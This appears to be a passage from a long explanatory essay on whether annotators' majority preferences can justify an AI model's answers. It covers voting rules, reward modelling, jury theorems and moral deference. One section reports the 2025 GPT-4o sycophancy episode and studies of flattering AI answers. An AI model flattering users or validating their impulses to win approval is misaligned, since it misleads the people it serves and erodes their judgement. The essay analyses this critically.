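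Mackie objected to the independence condition too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with the US presidential election of 2000. Under Arrow's condition, society's ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush cannot depend on what voters think of anyone else. That seems right for Abraham Lincoln, who was not running, but the condition also excludes voters' views of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and whom nobody would ordinarily call irrelevant.

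I think Mackie's reply defeats Riker's general conclusion. Arrow proved that no rule works well for *every* combination of rankings, but one may still work well for the combination we have. If ninety of a hundred people rank A first and the rest rank it second, any sensible rule will pick A. However, Mackie's evidence comes from elections and legislatures, where parties and long public argument help organise people's opinions. It may not carry over to annotators comparing answers to moral questions.

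### How much the choice of rule matters

Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three established rules pick three different winners from the same 23 ballots. Four people rank A, B, C; four rank A, C, B; nine rank B, C, A; four rank C, A, B; and two rank C, B, A.

| Rule | How it works here | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20 | C |
| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out; A then beats B by 12 to 11 | A |
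| Ranked pairs | The majorities form a cycle, so the rule ignores the narrowest, which is A's win over B | B |

Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* treats the choice between such rules as itself a value judgement. This most damages the vote's authority if the defender holds that an answer is good because the group prefers it. If the rankings support three different answers about what the group prefers, the defender needs a reason for choosing one rule that does not itself come from the group's preferences. If the vote is instead treated as evidence of which answer is good, disagreement between the rules is a sign that the evidence is weak, unless there is reason to think one rule is more accurate.

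Differences between voting rules matter least when a vote is used to make a decision. If friends agree to choose a restaurant by Borda count, a friend who loses is still bound by the result, even if another rule would have given a different one. But she is bound because she agreed to the rule, and the dissenter has made no such agreement with the developer.

Anyone judging the claim should therefore ask for the full ballots, not just the winner, and run them through several reasonable rules. If A wins under all of them, the dissenter gains little by pointing out that the results could have differed. If the winner depends on the rule, the developer should explain why it chose its rule and show that it did so before it knew the result. It also matters who drew up the options, whether people voted on answers or on principles, and whether anyone tried to find out how much the losers stood to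 lose. A developer that offered only A and B has no ballots on C, so it cannot rule out that a majority would have preferred C to A.

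## How a reward model combines disagreeing judgements

Developers who train an assistant with RLHF choose a formula for predicting which of two answers a person will prefer, then fit the reward model's scores to the annotators' choices. This is ordinary statistical estimation when the annotators broadly agree. But if sixty prefer A and forty prefer B, the same calculation also determines whose preference prevails and by how much. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyses reward modelling as a voting rule that developers apply without naming it. Anyone who defends the assistant by citing the annotators' votes also has to defend the rule used to combine them.

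### From comparisons to scores

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If *r(A)* and *r(B)* are the scores of two answers, then

*P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))*.

*P(A ≻ B)* is the probability that a person prefers A to B, *exp* is the exponential function, and *σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))* turns any number into a probability. The probability that a person prefers A depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. A gap of 0 means people split evenly, a gap of 1 means 73 per cent prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 means 95 per cent do.

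To find the scores, the developer minimises the logistic loss:

*L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))))*.

The sum runs over all comparisons in the dataset. In each one, *x* is the prompt, *y⁺* is the answer the annotator preferred and *y⁻* is the one she rejected. A term is close to zero if the preferred answer scores much higher, and large if the rejected answer scores much higher. With sixty votes for A and forty for B, the loss is lowest when A scores 0.41 more than B, because the formula then predicts a 60/40 split.

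The formula assumes that everybody shares one score for each answer and that people choose with some randomness. On that assumption, the forty who picked B share the same scores as the sixty who picked A, and picked the lower-scoring answer by chance. The votes would look the same whether all hundred people leaned slightly towards A, or sixty firmly preferred A and forty firmly preferred B.

Finally, the developer trains the language model to maximise

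*E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)*.

Here *π* is the model in training, which assigns a probability to each answer *y* for each prompt *x*, and *π₀* is the model before this stage. *E[r(x, y)]* is the average score of the answers that *π* gives. *KL(π ‖ π₀)*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities have moved from those of *π₀*. The developer chooses the positive number *β*, and a larger *β* reduces the penalty for moving away from *π₀*. At the exact optimum, each answer's probability under *π* is proportional to its probability under *π₀* multiplied by *exp(β · r(x, y))*.

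Suppose the original model gave A and B equally often. With *β* = 1, the trained assistant gives A 60 per cent of the time, which matches the vote. With *β* = 5 it gives A 88 per cent of the time, and with *β* = 10 more than 98 per cent. The effect of the forty votes for B on what people read therefore depends on *β*, which none of the hundred voted on.

### Why the scores follow average win rates

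With only two answers, the majority's choice always gets the higher score. With more answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda score, which is how often each answer is preferred, on average, when compared with the other options. This is the Borda count of the previous section, expressed as a proportion instead of points. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this result for RLHF, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had published the central equation in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments.

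Suppose one prompt has *n* answers, annotators compare every pair equally often, and the developer has enough data to know the exact share *P(y ≻ z)* of people who prefer *y* to *z*.

1. Raise the score of one answer *y* slightly and leave the others alone. The loss from comparing *y* with *z* changes at the rate *σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)*, which is the predicted win rate minus the actual one.
2. At the scores that minimise the loss, these changes add up to zero, so *Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y ≻ z)*, where both sums run over every *z* other than *y*. Dividing by *n* − 1 shows that the average predicted win rate of *y* equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score.
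3. Add a comparison of *y* with itself and count it as half a win on both sides. The left side is now *f(r(y))*, where *f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z))* over all *n* answers. The function *f* is the same whichever answer we started with.
4. *f(t)* rises as *t* rises, so one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The proof holds even if people do not choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. It does assume unlimited data, and it lets each answer have any score, whereas a real reward model calculates scores from features that answers share. The loss must also have a minimum. If one answer won every comparison, raising its score would always reduce the loss further, so developers often add a small penalty on large scores. The result still holds with this penalty.

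The theorem still holds when annotators compare some answers more often than others, as long as the developer draws both answers in each pair independently from the same distribution. But the average then gives more weight to wins against the answers that come up most often.

### An answer that sixty people rank below A

Suppose the developer adds a third answer, C, which paraphrases B but has a clumsy last sentence. The sixty rank A first, B second and C third, and the forty rank B first, C second and A third.

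| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | – | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | – | 0.20 | −1.24 |

B now has the highest score, although sixty of the hundred people still prefer A to B. No set of scores can fit all three comparisons. The unanimous vote for B over C requires a large gap between those two, while the 60/40 vote for A over C requires a small one, so the fitted scores put B above A. They predict that 42 per cent of people prefer A to B, but the actual figure is 60 per cent. If the original model gave the three answers equally often and *β* is 5, the trained assistant gives B about 82 per cent of the time. Without C, it would have given A 88 per cent of the time.

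The dissenter who preferred B now gets the answer she wanted, and the sixty who preferred A have a complaint. The developer cannot tell them they were outvoted. A would still have won if 21 of them had falsely claimed that C is better than B.

A defender of the Borda score could reply that B is the better compromise because nobody ranks it last, while forty people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the score as favouring broad acceptability, and they report the standard criticism that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. The forty people's rankings also give a little information about how strongly they dislike A, since they prefer C to A even though C is a worse version of B. If C were a dreadful answer, that preference would be good evidence of strong dislike. C is only slightly clumsier than B, so the preference shows very little, but the Borda score treats the two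 cases alike.

### Near-duplicates and a proposed repair

B's advantage comes from C's presence in the comparisons. If the developer draws the answers in each pair at random, B overtakes A once C accounts for more than a fifth of the draws. Developers usually get these answers by sampling from a language model, and Halpern and colleagues point out that such samples tend to contain many versions of a few basic answers. A model that often rephrases its two-sided answers could therefore help the two-sided answer win, whatever people think of it.

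Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed that when a near-copy of an answer is added, the copy should get almost the same score as the original and the other scores should stay almost unchanged. They proved that ordinary Bradley-Terry training does not meet this standard and suggested weighting each answer by how distinctive it is. The developer represents answers as points in a space where similar answers lie close together, then weights each answer by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer. Two near-copies therefore split roughly the weight that one of them would have alone.

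Suppose A gets a weight of a half, and B and C get a quarter each. If comparing an answer with itself counts as half a win, A's weighted average is 0.55 and B's is 0.575, so B still beats A despite the repair. The guarantee fails because it assumes that people's preferences change gradually as answers change, so that they split almost evenly between near-copies. A vote of 100 to 0 for B over C fits that assumption poorly. Under ordinary training, B overtakes A if more than 80 people prefer B to C. The repaired version raises that threshold to 90.

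A loses because C is slightly but unmistakably worse than B. If C were an exact copy of B, people would split evenly between the two and A would still win. Letting annotators say that two answers are about equally good would help, because if everyone said this of B and C and the developer counted it as half a win for each, A would win. The repair also depends on someone deciding which answers are similar, and two answers that differ by one "not" may be close in wording but opposite in meaning.

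### Unanimous preferences that the scores reverse

If a reward model can give every answer its own score, an answer that everybody prefers to another always scores higher, because it has the higher Borda score. Real reward models have to score answers that were not in their training data, so they calculate scores from features. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that such a model can contradict a unanimous preference. They considered rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features, and constructed a case in which every annotator prefers one answer to another but the weights that minimise the loss give the second answer the higher score.

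Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, illustrate the problem using one voter. Their example works with the following numbers, where the two features could be warmth and accuracy.

| Answer | Warmth | Accuracy | Value to the voter (0.5 × warmth + accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

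Suppose a voter prefers the first of three answers to the other two, and the third to the second. The first is much warmer than the others, and the third is slightly less warm than the second. If the developer limits the overall size of the reward model's weights, putting nearly all the weight on warmth reduces the loss most, because two of the three comparisons involve the first answer. The model then scores the third answer below the second, contrary to the voter's preference. With several voters, disagreement has a similar effect even if the developer sets no limit, because a large weight on a disputed feature produces large losses on the comparisons that went the other way.

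This failure can occur even when the features are detailed enough to express what people think. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that, in the construction by Ge and colleagues, some set of weights would have reproduced the majority's ranking of every pair, but minimising the loss does not select it. Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible reward models can fail too, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. They also show that weighted sums do respect unanimous preferences if the comparisons are spread equally over all directions in the feature space and the two answers are the same distance apart in every pair. Few real datasets meet these conditions, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing their comparisons carefully.

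These cases are constructed, so they do not show how often deployed reward models score a unanimously preferred answer lower. Hollender and Kraiczy also note that many annotators are unlikely to all agree, so they treat written principles such as helpfulness and honesty as the voters. Still, even if everyone preferred an answer, the reward model may not score it higher, and developers should check.

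### What single comparisons cannot show about welfare

A 60/40 vote does not record how much each side stands to gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank answers by average welfare from such votes alone, even with unlimited data. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college applications. Most users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention it less, and some poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

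If people choose partly at random, their choices reveal something about how strongly they feel, because a person who cares a lot chooses more consistently. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how far this helps. In their model, each person's welfare *u* from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and she prefers *y* to *z* with probability *σ(η(u(y) − u(z)))*, where *η* measures how reliably people pick the answer that is better for them (the paper writes *β*). They define distortion as the best average welfare any model could achieve divided by the average welfare the trained model achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means people may get only a fifth of the welfare they could have had.

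Gölz and colleagues show that some distortion is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose *η* is 10 and there are a thousand people. One special answer gives 165 of them a welfare of 1 and the other 835 nothing. Every other answer gives the 835 a welfare of 0.04 and the 165 nothing. The 165 nearly always choose the special answer when they see it, and the 835 choose against it about 60 per cent of the time, so it wins almost exactly half its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another, so the developer cannot identify the special answer, although it produces about five times as much welfare as any other.

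The general lower bound is *(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))*, which is close to *η/2* when *η* is large. It grows with *η* because people who choose very reliably make the same choice whether they care a little or a lot.

| Method | Distortion if the model can change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about *η/2* | At least about *η/2* |
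| RLHF | Between about *η* and a multiple of *η²* | Can grow exponentially with *η* |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About *η/2* | About *η/2* |

The exponential result for RLHF arises when annotators mostly compare two answers with a third that the trained model can hardly ever give, rather than with each other. The two answers' scores then reflect how they did against the third, and can be a very poor guide to which of the two is better. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether this can happen when the answers being compared are sampled from the original model. All these figures describe the worst case, so they don't imply that a typical assistant delivers a fifth of the possible welfare, but they are a reason not to describe a reward score as average benefit to users.

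Asking each person for slightly more information can help a lot. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of voter and how common each type is. How long people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Maximal lotteries assign each answer a probability instead of a single score. The probabilities are chosen so that, on average, at least as many people favour the drawn answer as oppose it when it is compared with any other answer or mixture of answers. In the example above, A beats B and C by 60 to 40 each, so the lottery always selects A. When majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery divides the probability among several answers. In the previous section's cycle between a verdict, a two-sided answer and a referral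 to a doctor, the probabilities are 34, 32 and 34 per cent, and no alternative beats this mixture.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, applies the same idea to whole language models. The developer looks for a model whose answers people would prefer to those of any rival model at least half the time, usually by training it against versions of itself. In practice the developer also penalises the model for moving too far from the original, as in RLHF.

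As the table shows, this method achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee when each person makes one comparison. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the method always picks it. Adding exact copies of an answer does not change the result, but adding near-copies can, however similar they are.

These improvements help the sixty more than the forty. The lottery selects A every time, whether A's majority is 60 to 40 or 99 to 1, so the original dissenter would have the same complaint again. A defender who thinks the majority should prevail has good reason to prefer this method to ordinary RLHF, but still has to explain why the majority's preference should override the dissenter's.

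### The reply that real labelling follows the majority

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice when it fails so many conditions of social choice theory. They answer that developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair of answers, because a second judgement would double the cost. Every win rate in the data is then 0 or 1, so an answer's Borda score depends only on how many of its comparisons it won. They prove that an answer that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score, and that if the comparisons form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it.

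The proof concerns the labels the developer collected, which may differ from what most people prefer. Suppose the developer picks a different person at random from the hundred to judge each of the three pairs. The person who compares A with B chooses A with probability 0.6, and so does the person who compares A with C. Everyone chooses B over C. A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. B wins both its comparisons whenever the person who compares A with B chooses B, which happens 40 per cent of the time. In the other 24 per cent of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three answers tie. The method is therefore more likely to pick B than A, even though it follows every majority in the labels.

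| How the developer collects and uses the judgements | Answer with the highest score |
|---|---|
| All hundred judge every pair, and the developer keeps the proportions | B |
| All hundred judge every pair, and the developer keeps only each majority's choice | A |
| A different random person judges each pair | B 40%, A 36%, tie 24% |
| One random person ranks all three answers | A 60%, B 40% |

The last row resembles OpenAI's InstructGPT procedure, quoted by Xiao and colleagues, in which a labeller ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt. That labeller is a dictator in Arrow's sense for that prompt. But a reward model does not learn each prompt separately. If a hundred callers ask nearly the same question and a different person judges the answers each time, a model that treats those prompts alike will fit the overall proportions, which again produces Borda scores.

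Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a result of limited budgets. When several people judge each pair, they recommend keeping only the majority's choice, as in the second row. This gives the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by a majority. Halpern and colleagues say that many developers already reduce their labels this way. Keeping only the majority's choice removes the effect of C in the example, but it also makes a 51 to 49 vote count the same as a unanimous one. Xiao and colleagues also observe that a model which gives only the majority's answer ignores the minority entirely.

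The reply shows that RLHF need not override majorities, and that a developer can prevent this at little cost. But it does not justify claiming that "the majority chose this answer" when the developer has only one person's judgement of each pair. The number of people who judged each pair can change which answer wins, and the developer may have chosen that number to fit its budget.

### What to ask the developer to disclose

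*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) suggests that the conditions of social choice theory can serve as an "audit vocabulary" for trained systems. To apply these conditions, an outsider needs to know how the developer turned judgements into scores. The final scores are not enough, partly because a single number does not show whether people disagreed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues demonstrated this with a public dataset in which annotators had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 4 per cent of the prompts, while a model trained on both sets did so for 25 per cent. They then trained models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one.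 In one version, the features of the answer accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77 per cent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent on the combined data. A developer could use such a drop to detect conflicting judgements, even without a record of who the annotators were or what instructions they had.

Someone judging a claim about the vote could ask for the following.

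1. **The number of people who judged each pair, and what the developer did when they disagreed.** It may have kept the proportions or only the majority's choice. If one person judged each pair, the developer should not describe the result as a majority's preference.
2. **Where the answers came from.** The developer should say how it chose the pairs, how many of the answers were near-copies, and whether the winner changes when it merges or reweights them.
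3. **How often the reward model contradicts the people it learned from.** The developer can take pairs that it did not use in training, have many people judge each one, and count how often the model gives the higher score to the answer that most or all of them rejected.
4. **Whether it combined answers to different questions.** Judgements of what is helpful, what is harmless and what the annotator personally likes can each be sound and still produce a score that answers none of those questions.
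5. **What the final training did to the proportions.** The developer should report how often the assistant gave A and B before and after this stage. If sixty of a hundred people preferred A and the assistant now gives it 98 per cent of the time, the developer should explain why it chose so strong a setting.

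## Whether a majority's preference is evidence that the dissenter is wrong

Suppose the developer discloses everything on that list, and its records show that all hundred people judged the pair and sixty preferred A. The defender may argue that so many people are unlikely to be wrong. This argument treats the vote as evidence, which the dissenter should weigh as she would a second medical opinion.

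### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet, who described majority cycles in 1785, proved a result in the same year that is much more favourable to majorities. Suppose a group votes between two options, exactly one of which is correct. The theorem has two assumptions:

1. **Competence.** Each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct option, and *p* is greater than ½.
2. **Independence.** Whether one voter is right makes no difference to the probability that another is right.

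The probability that a majority of *n* voters is right, for odd *n*, is then

*P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ*,

where the sum runs over every *k* greater than *n*/2, and *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. Condorcet's theorem is that *P* rises as the group grows and approaches 1. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 57 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 about 84 per cent, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent. The votes behave like tosses of a slightly biased coin. The more tosses there are, the closer the share of correct votes tends to be to 55 per cent, and the less likely it is to fall below half. If each voter is right only 45 per cent of the time, the same figures are the probabilities that the majority is *wrong*.

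These figures apply before anyone has voted. The dissenter already knows the count, so she needs a slightly different calculation. Each vote for A multiplies the odds in A's favour by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each vote for B divides them by the same amount. Forty votes on each side cancel out, leaving 20 for A, so if she starts with even odds, she ends with odds of *(p/(1 − p))²⁰* for A. If *p* is 55 per cent, the odds are about 55 to 1 for A. If it is 51 per cent, they are only about 2 to 1, and if it is 45 per cent, they are about 55 to 1 for B. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on *p*, which she cannot learn from the vote.

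### Errors that people share

A secret ballot keeps voters from copying each other, but that isn't enough to make their votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never meet can still make the same mistakes if they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or worked in the same noisy room. When one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

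Suppose the voters' shared background helps them on three quarters of questions, where each is right 60 per cent of the time, and misleads them on the rest, where each is right 40 per cent of the time. Each voter is still right 55 per cent of the time overall.

| Number of voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 101 | 84% | 74% |
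| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 75% |

With a shared background, the extra 900 voters add almost nothing, and no number of voters can raise the figure above 75 per cent. The dissenter would expect the same 60/40 split whether the background had helped people towards A or misled them towards it, so her odds for A are 3 to 1 instead of 55 to 1.

Philosophers and economists have tried to repair the Condorcet jury theorem by requiring votes to be independent only once the influences voters share are held fixed. That is more realistic, but the competence assumption then requires voters to be right more than half the time under every combination of influences, including the misleading ones. Franz Dietrich pointed out that holding more influences fixed makes independence more plausible but competence less plausible.

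Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a weaker version of Condorcet's jury theorem in 2013. It requires only that helpful circumstances are at least as common as equally misleading ones. For example, circumstances in which each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right must be at least as common as those in which each has a 40 per cent chance. Larger groups are then still at least as reliable as smaller ones, but, as in the example above, their reliability levels off. The limit is the probability that the circumstances are helpful plus half the probability that they are neutral. Goodin and Spiekermann's *An epistemic theory of democracy* likewise reinterprets competence and independence so that jury theorems can apply to real electorates. These weaker versions are a much better basis for trusting majorities than Condorcet's own, but they do not support the claim that a large enough majority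 is practically never wrong.

They also change how reliable the dissenter's own judgement has to be. She was one of the forty, so she should leave out her own vote and consider the other ninety-nine, who favour A by 21. If their errors are independent and each is right 55 per cent of the time, she should still think B more likely only if she is right more than 98 per cent of the time on such questions. If they share the background in the table and she does not, she needs to be right more than 75 per cent of the time, which is still a lot to claim on a contested moral question.

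### The liking for agreement

People who rate AI answers are known to share at least one error, a preference for answers that agree with them or flatter them. Researchers call the resulting behaviour in AI systems sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

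Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a small number of users tried it and seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users, which it later called the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The aggregate preference was wrong here, and a few dissenters had noticed a real problem. But OpenAI had changed several things at once and published no figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

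Controlled studies support the same suspicion. Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). People who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the system more.

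This bias may roughly cancel out if each person prefers the answer that matches her own opinion and opinions are evenly divided. It distorts the result if most voters start with the same opinion, or if an answer would flatter any reader. Suppose seventy of the hundred already agreed with the verdict in A. Some of them may have chosen A for that reason, and the count would then mostly measure what people thought before they read either answer. The developer could check by showing a similar group a version of A with the opposite verdict. If far fewer people choose that version, the first group was not judging whether an assistant should give verdicts.

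### What the theorem needs when the subject is value

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct option the theorems' main metaphysical assumption. That option must also be correct whatever the voters choose. Moral realism meets this condition, and so does Firth's ideal observer theory, since there could be a fact about what an ideal observer would approve of even if all of a hundred voters got it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a moral fact people constructed together would also meet it, provided they did so before the vote. But if A is better *because* those hundred people prefer it, they could not have been mistaken, and the theorems add nothing. A defender of aggregation therefore cannot treat the same vote both as what makes an option better and as evidence that it is better.

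The voters also have to be judging that fact, and someone who picks A because it is short is not. Coyne notes that a developer that asks annotators which output they prefer need not be asking them for evidence of anything. Still, if each voter picks the answer she thinks would serve her own interests, and is usually right, the majority's choice is good evidence of which answer serves most people's interests. The dissenter can accept that and still think it wrong for the advice service to give verdicts.

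Steingrüber and Baum observe that democratic approaches to AI often start from uncertainty about which moral views are correct, and even about whether any are. This may be in tension with arguing from the jury theorem, which assumes that there is a correct answer. But the two are compatible, because a person can be unsure whether there is a moral fact and still think that, if there is one, the majority has probably found it.

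Uncertainty about how to find moral facts is harder to set aside. The defender needs some way to check that voters are right more than half the time. A developer can test annotators on medicine doses by checking their answers against a reliable reference book. Assisted dying has no such book that both sides accept, and checking answers against the developer's own view would assume that view is correct. Large majorities have been wrong about some moral questions that now seem settled, including slavery, so those questions may not show that voters are reliable.

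Steingrüber and Baum also point out that defenders of rule by experts can use the theorem. If eleven people are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 92 per cent of the time, which is better than the majority of 101 people who are each right 55 per cent of the time. So even if the theorem applies, it supports asking a large public only if nobody can identify a smaller group that is sufficiently more accurate, or if the smaller group's members all make the same mistakes.

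### Deferring to other people about morality

Even if the vote is fairly good evidence, many philosophers think that the dissenter should not adopt a moral view just because other people hold it. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, uses "pure moral testimony" to mean a moral claim given without reasons, such as a friend's statement that it is wrong to eat animals. Hardly anyone objects to trusting the friend about whether animals can suffer, but it seems odd to take her word for the moral conclusion.

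Hills explains the oddity by the value of moral understanding. A person who understands why something is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out what to say about similar cases. Someone who has only been told that it is wrong may know that it is, but be unable to do either. Hills gives the example of a shopkeeper who gives customers the right change only because somebody told him it was right. He does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. The dissenter would be in the same position if she gave callers A because sixty people preferred it, and she could give a caller no other reason for it.

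A vote is testimony without reasons. If the sixty had explained their votes, the dissenter could have assessed their reasons, and Hills does not object to that kind of advice. She also accepts that some people should defer, and cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. He should have trusted the women who told him that certain men were sexist.

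David Enoch defends deference more strongly. In *Moral Deference*, he argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal, and that this can require them to defer to someone with better moral judgement. In one of his examples, emotion easily sways his judgement about military action, while a colleague judges more carefully. They have often disagreed at first, and Enoch has later come to agree with the colleague. This gives him evidence that the colleague is more reliable, even without an independent list of correct answers. A single vote cannot give the dissenter similar evidence, but she would have it if she had repeatedly come to agree with the majority of such a panel after thinking for longer.

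Some philosophers object to moral deference because they think any competent person can work out moral truths for herself. Sarah McGrath replies that the extent of moral disagreement makes this hard to believe. If the claim is meant in a weaker sense, it is also true of a very long sum, and nobody minds if a person asks someone else for that answer. Fileva argues in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (2022) that all the major explanations of what is wrong with moral deference fail, including the appeal to understanding, but she defends a moderate version of the worry on other grounds.

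### Disagreement between equals

Even if Hills is right, the dissenter can't just ignore the sixty. In *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, Fritz distinguishes three responses to someone who disagrees: becoming less confident, suspending judgement, and switching to the other view because the other person holds it. Only the last is deference. The dissenter can become less sure about B without basing any moral belief on the majority's say-so, so Hills's argument gives her no reason not to.

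Whether the dissenter should become less sure depends on how much weight she should give the opinions of people who are as likely as she is to be right. David Christensen imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and another, who is equally good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident until they have checked. Adam Elga similarly argues that a person should give an equal's opinion the same weight as her own. Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out the evidence itself, since one of the two may have reasoned well and the other badly. But the person who reasoned badly usually feels just as sure, so Kelly's objection is of little practical help to the dissenter.

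Elga limits his own view with the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related questions. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she has no reason to count Beth as an equal on abortion. A dissenter could say the same of people whose views on religion, suffering and the duties of doctors all differ from hers. This reasoning makes it rather easy to dismiss one's opponents. It is also harder for the dissenter to use than it first appears, because the choice between A and B is about whether an assistant should give verdicts, and she may agree with many of the sixty about assisted dying itself and most other moral questions.

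She should lower her confidence if she has reason, independent of her view of this dispute, to think the voters were judging the same question, knew roughly what she knows and did not all make the same mistake. She should also remember that thirty-nine other people agreed with her. If she was nearly certain of B only because she assumed every thoughtful person preferred it, the vote should change her mind about that at once.

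None of this makes the vote binding on her, because her reason to doubt B depends only on the voters' reliability. She would have the same reason if she had come across their opinions by accident. Enoch's duty to avoid wrongdoing can turn her doubt into a reason to act, but what she should do still depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that giving a caller a wrong verdict is three times as bad as withholding a right one. She should then give A only if she is more than 75 per cent confident that it is the better answer. The 3 to 1 odds from the shared-background example are exactly 75 per cent, so they would not be enough.

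### When to count a majority as evidence

Anyone who claims that a majority's preference is evidence that the dissenter is wrong should first say what fact the vote is evidence of. "A is better" is too vague, because it could mean that A is morally right, that most users would benefit from it, or that most people in some society would approve of it. The developer should have asked the voters about that specific fact. The developer also needs a reason to think the voters do better than chance on questions of this kind, such as their record on similar questions that both sides now regard as settled.

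The number of voters matters much less than whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Ninety-nine people who were recruited through one website, read the same instructions and all like confident answers may provide little more evidence than a handful would. If A also wins among religious and secular voters, among doctors and former patients, and after the developer has reversed the verdict, a shared bias is less likely to explain the result. Discussion makes the voters' answers less independent, but it can still improve the evidence if they bring different information to it.

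The judge should then compare the vote with the other evidence, including the dissenter's reasons. If the dissenter has spent years answering such calls and can describe what happened when colleagues gave verdicts, her account may be better evidence than the preferences of sixty people who have never taken one.

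## Consent, service, equal say and public justification as grounds for binding a dissenter

A defender who can't show that the sixty were probably right may argue instead that their vote settled the matter. People often have to go along with decisions they think are mistaken, such as a court's judgment or a committee's choice of date. But a court's judgment binds only the parties to the case, so the defender has to explain how the vote came to have authority over the dissenter.

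### Wolff's argument against all authority

Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, argues that no decision can have authority over a responsible adult.

1. To have authority is to have a right to be obeyed, and to obey is to do what someone says because they say it.
2. Anyone who can choose and reason has a continuing duty to take responsibility for her actions, which includes judging for herself what she ought to do.
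3. A person who obeys lets someone else make that judgement.
4. So nobody can fulfil this duty and also accept a duty to obey.

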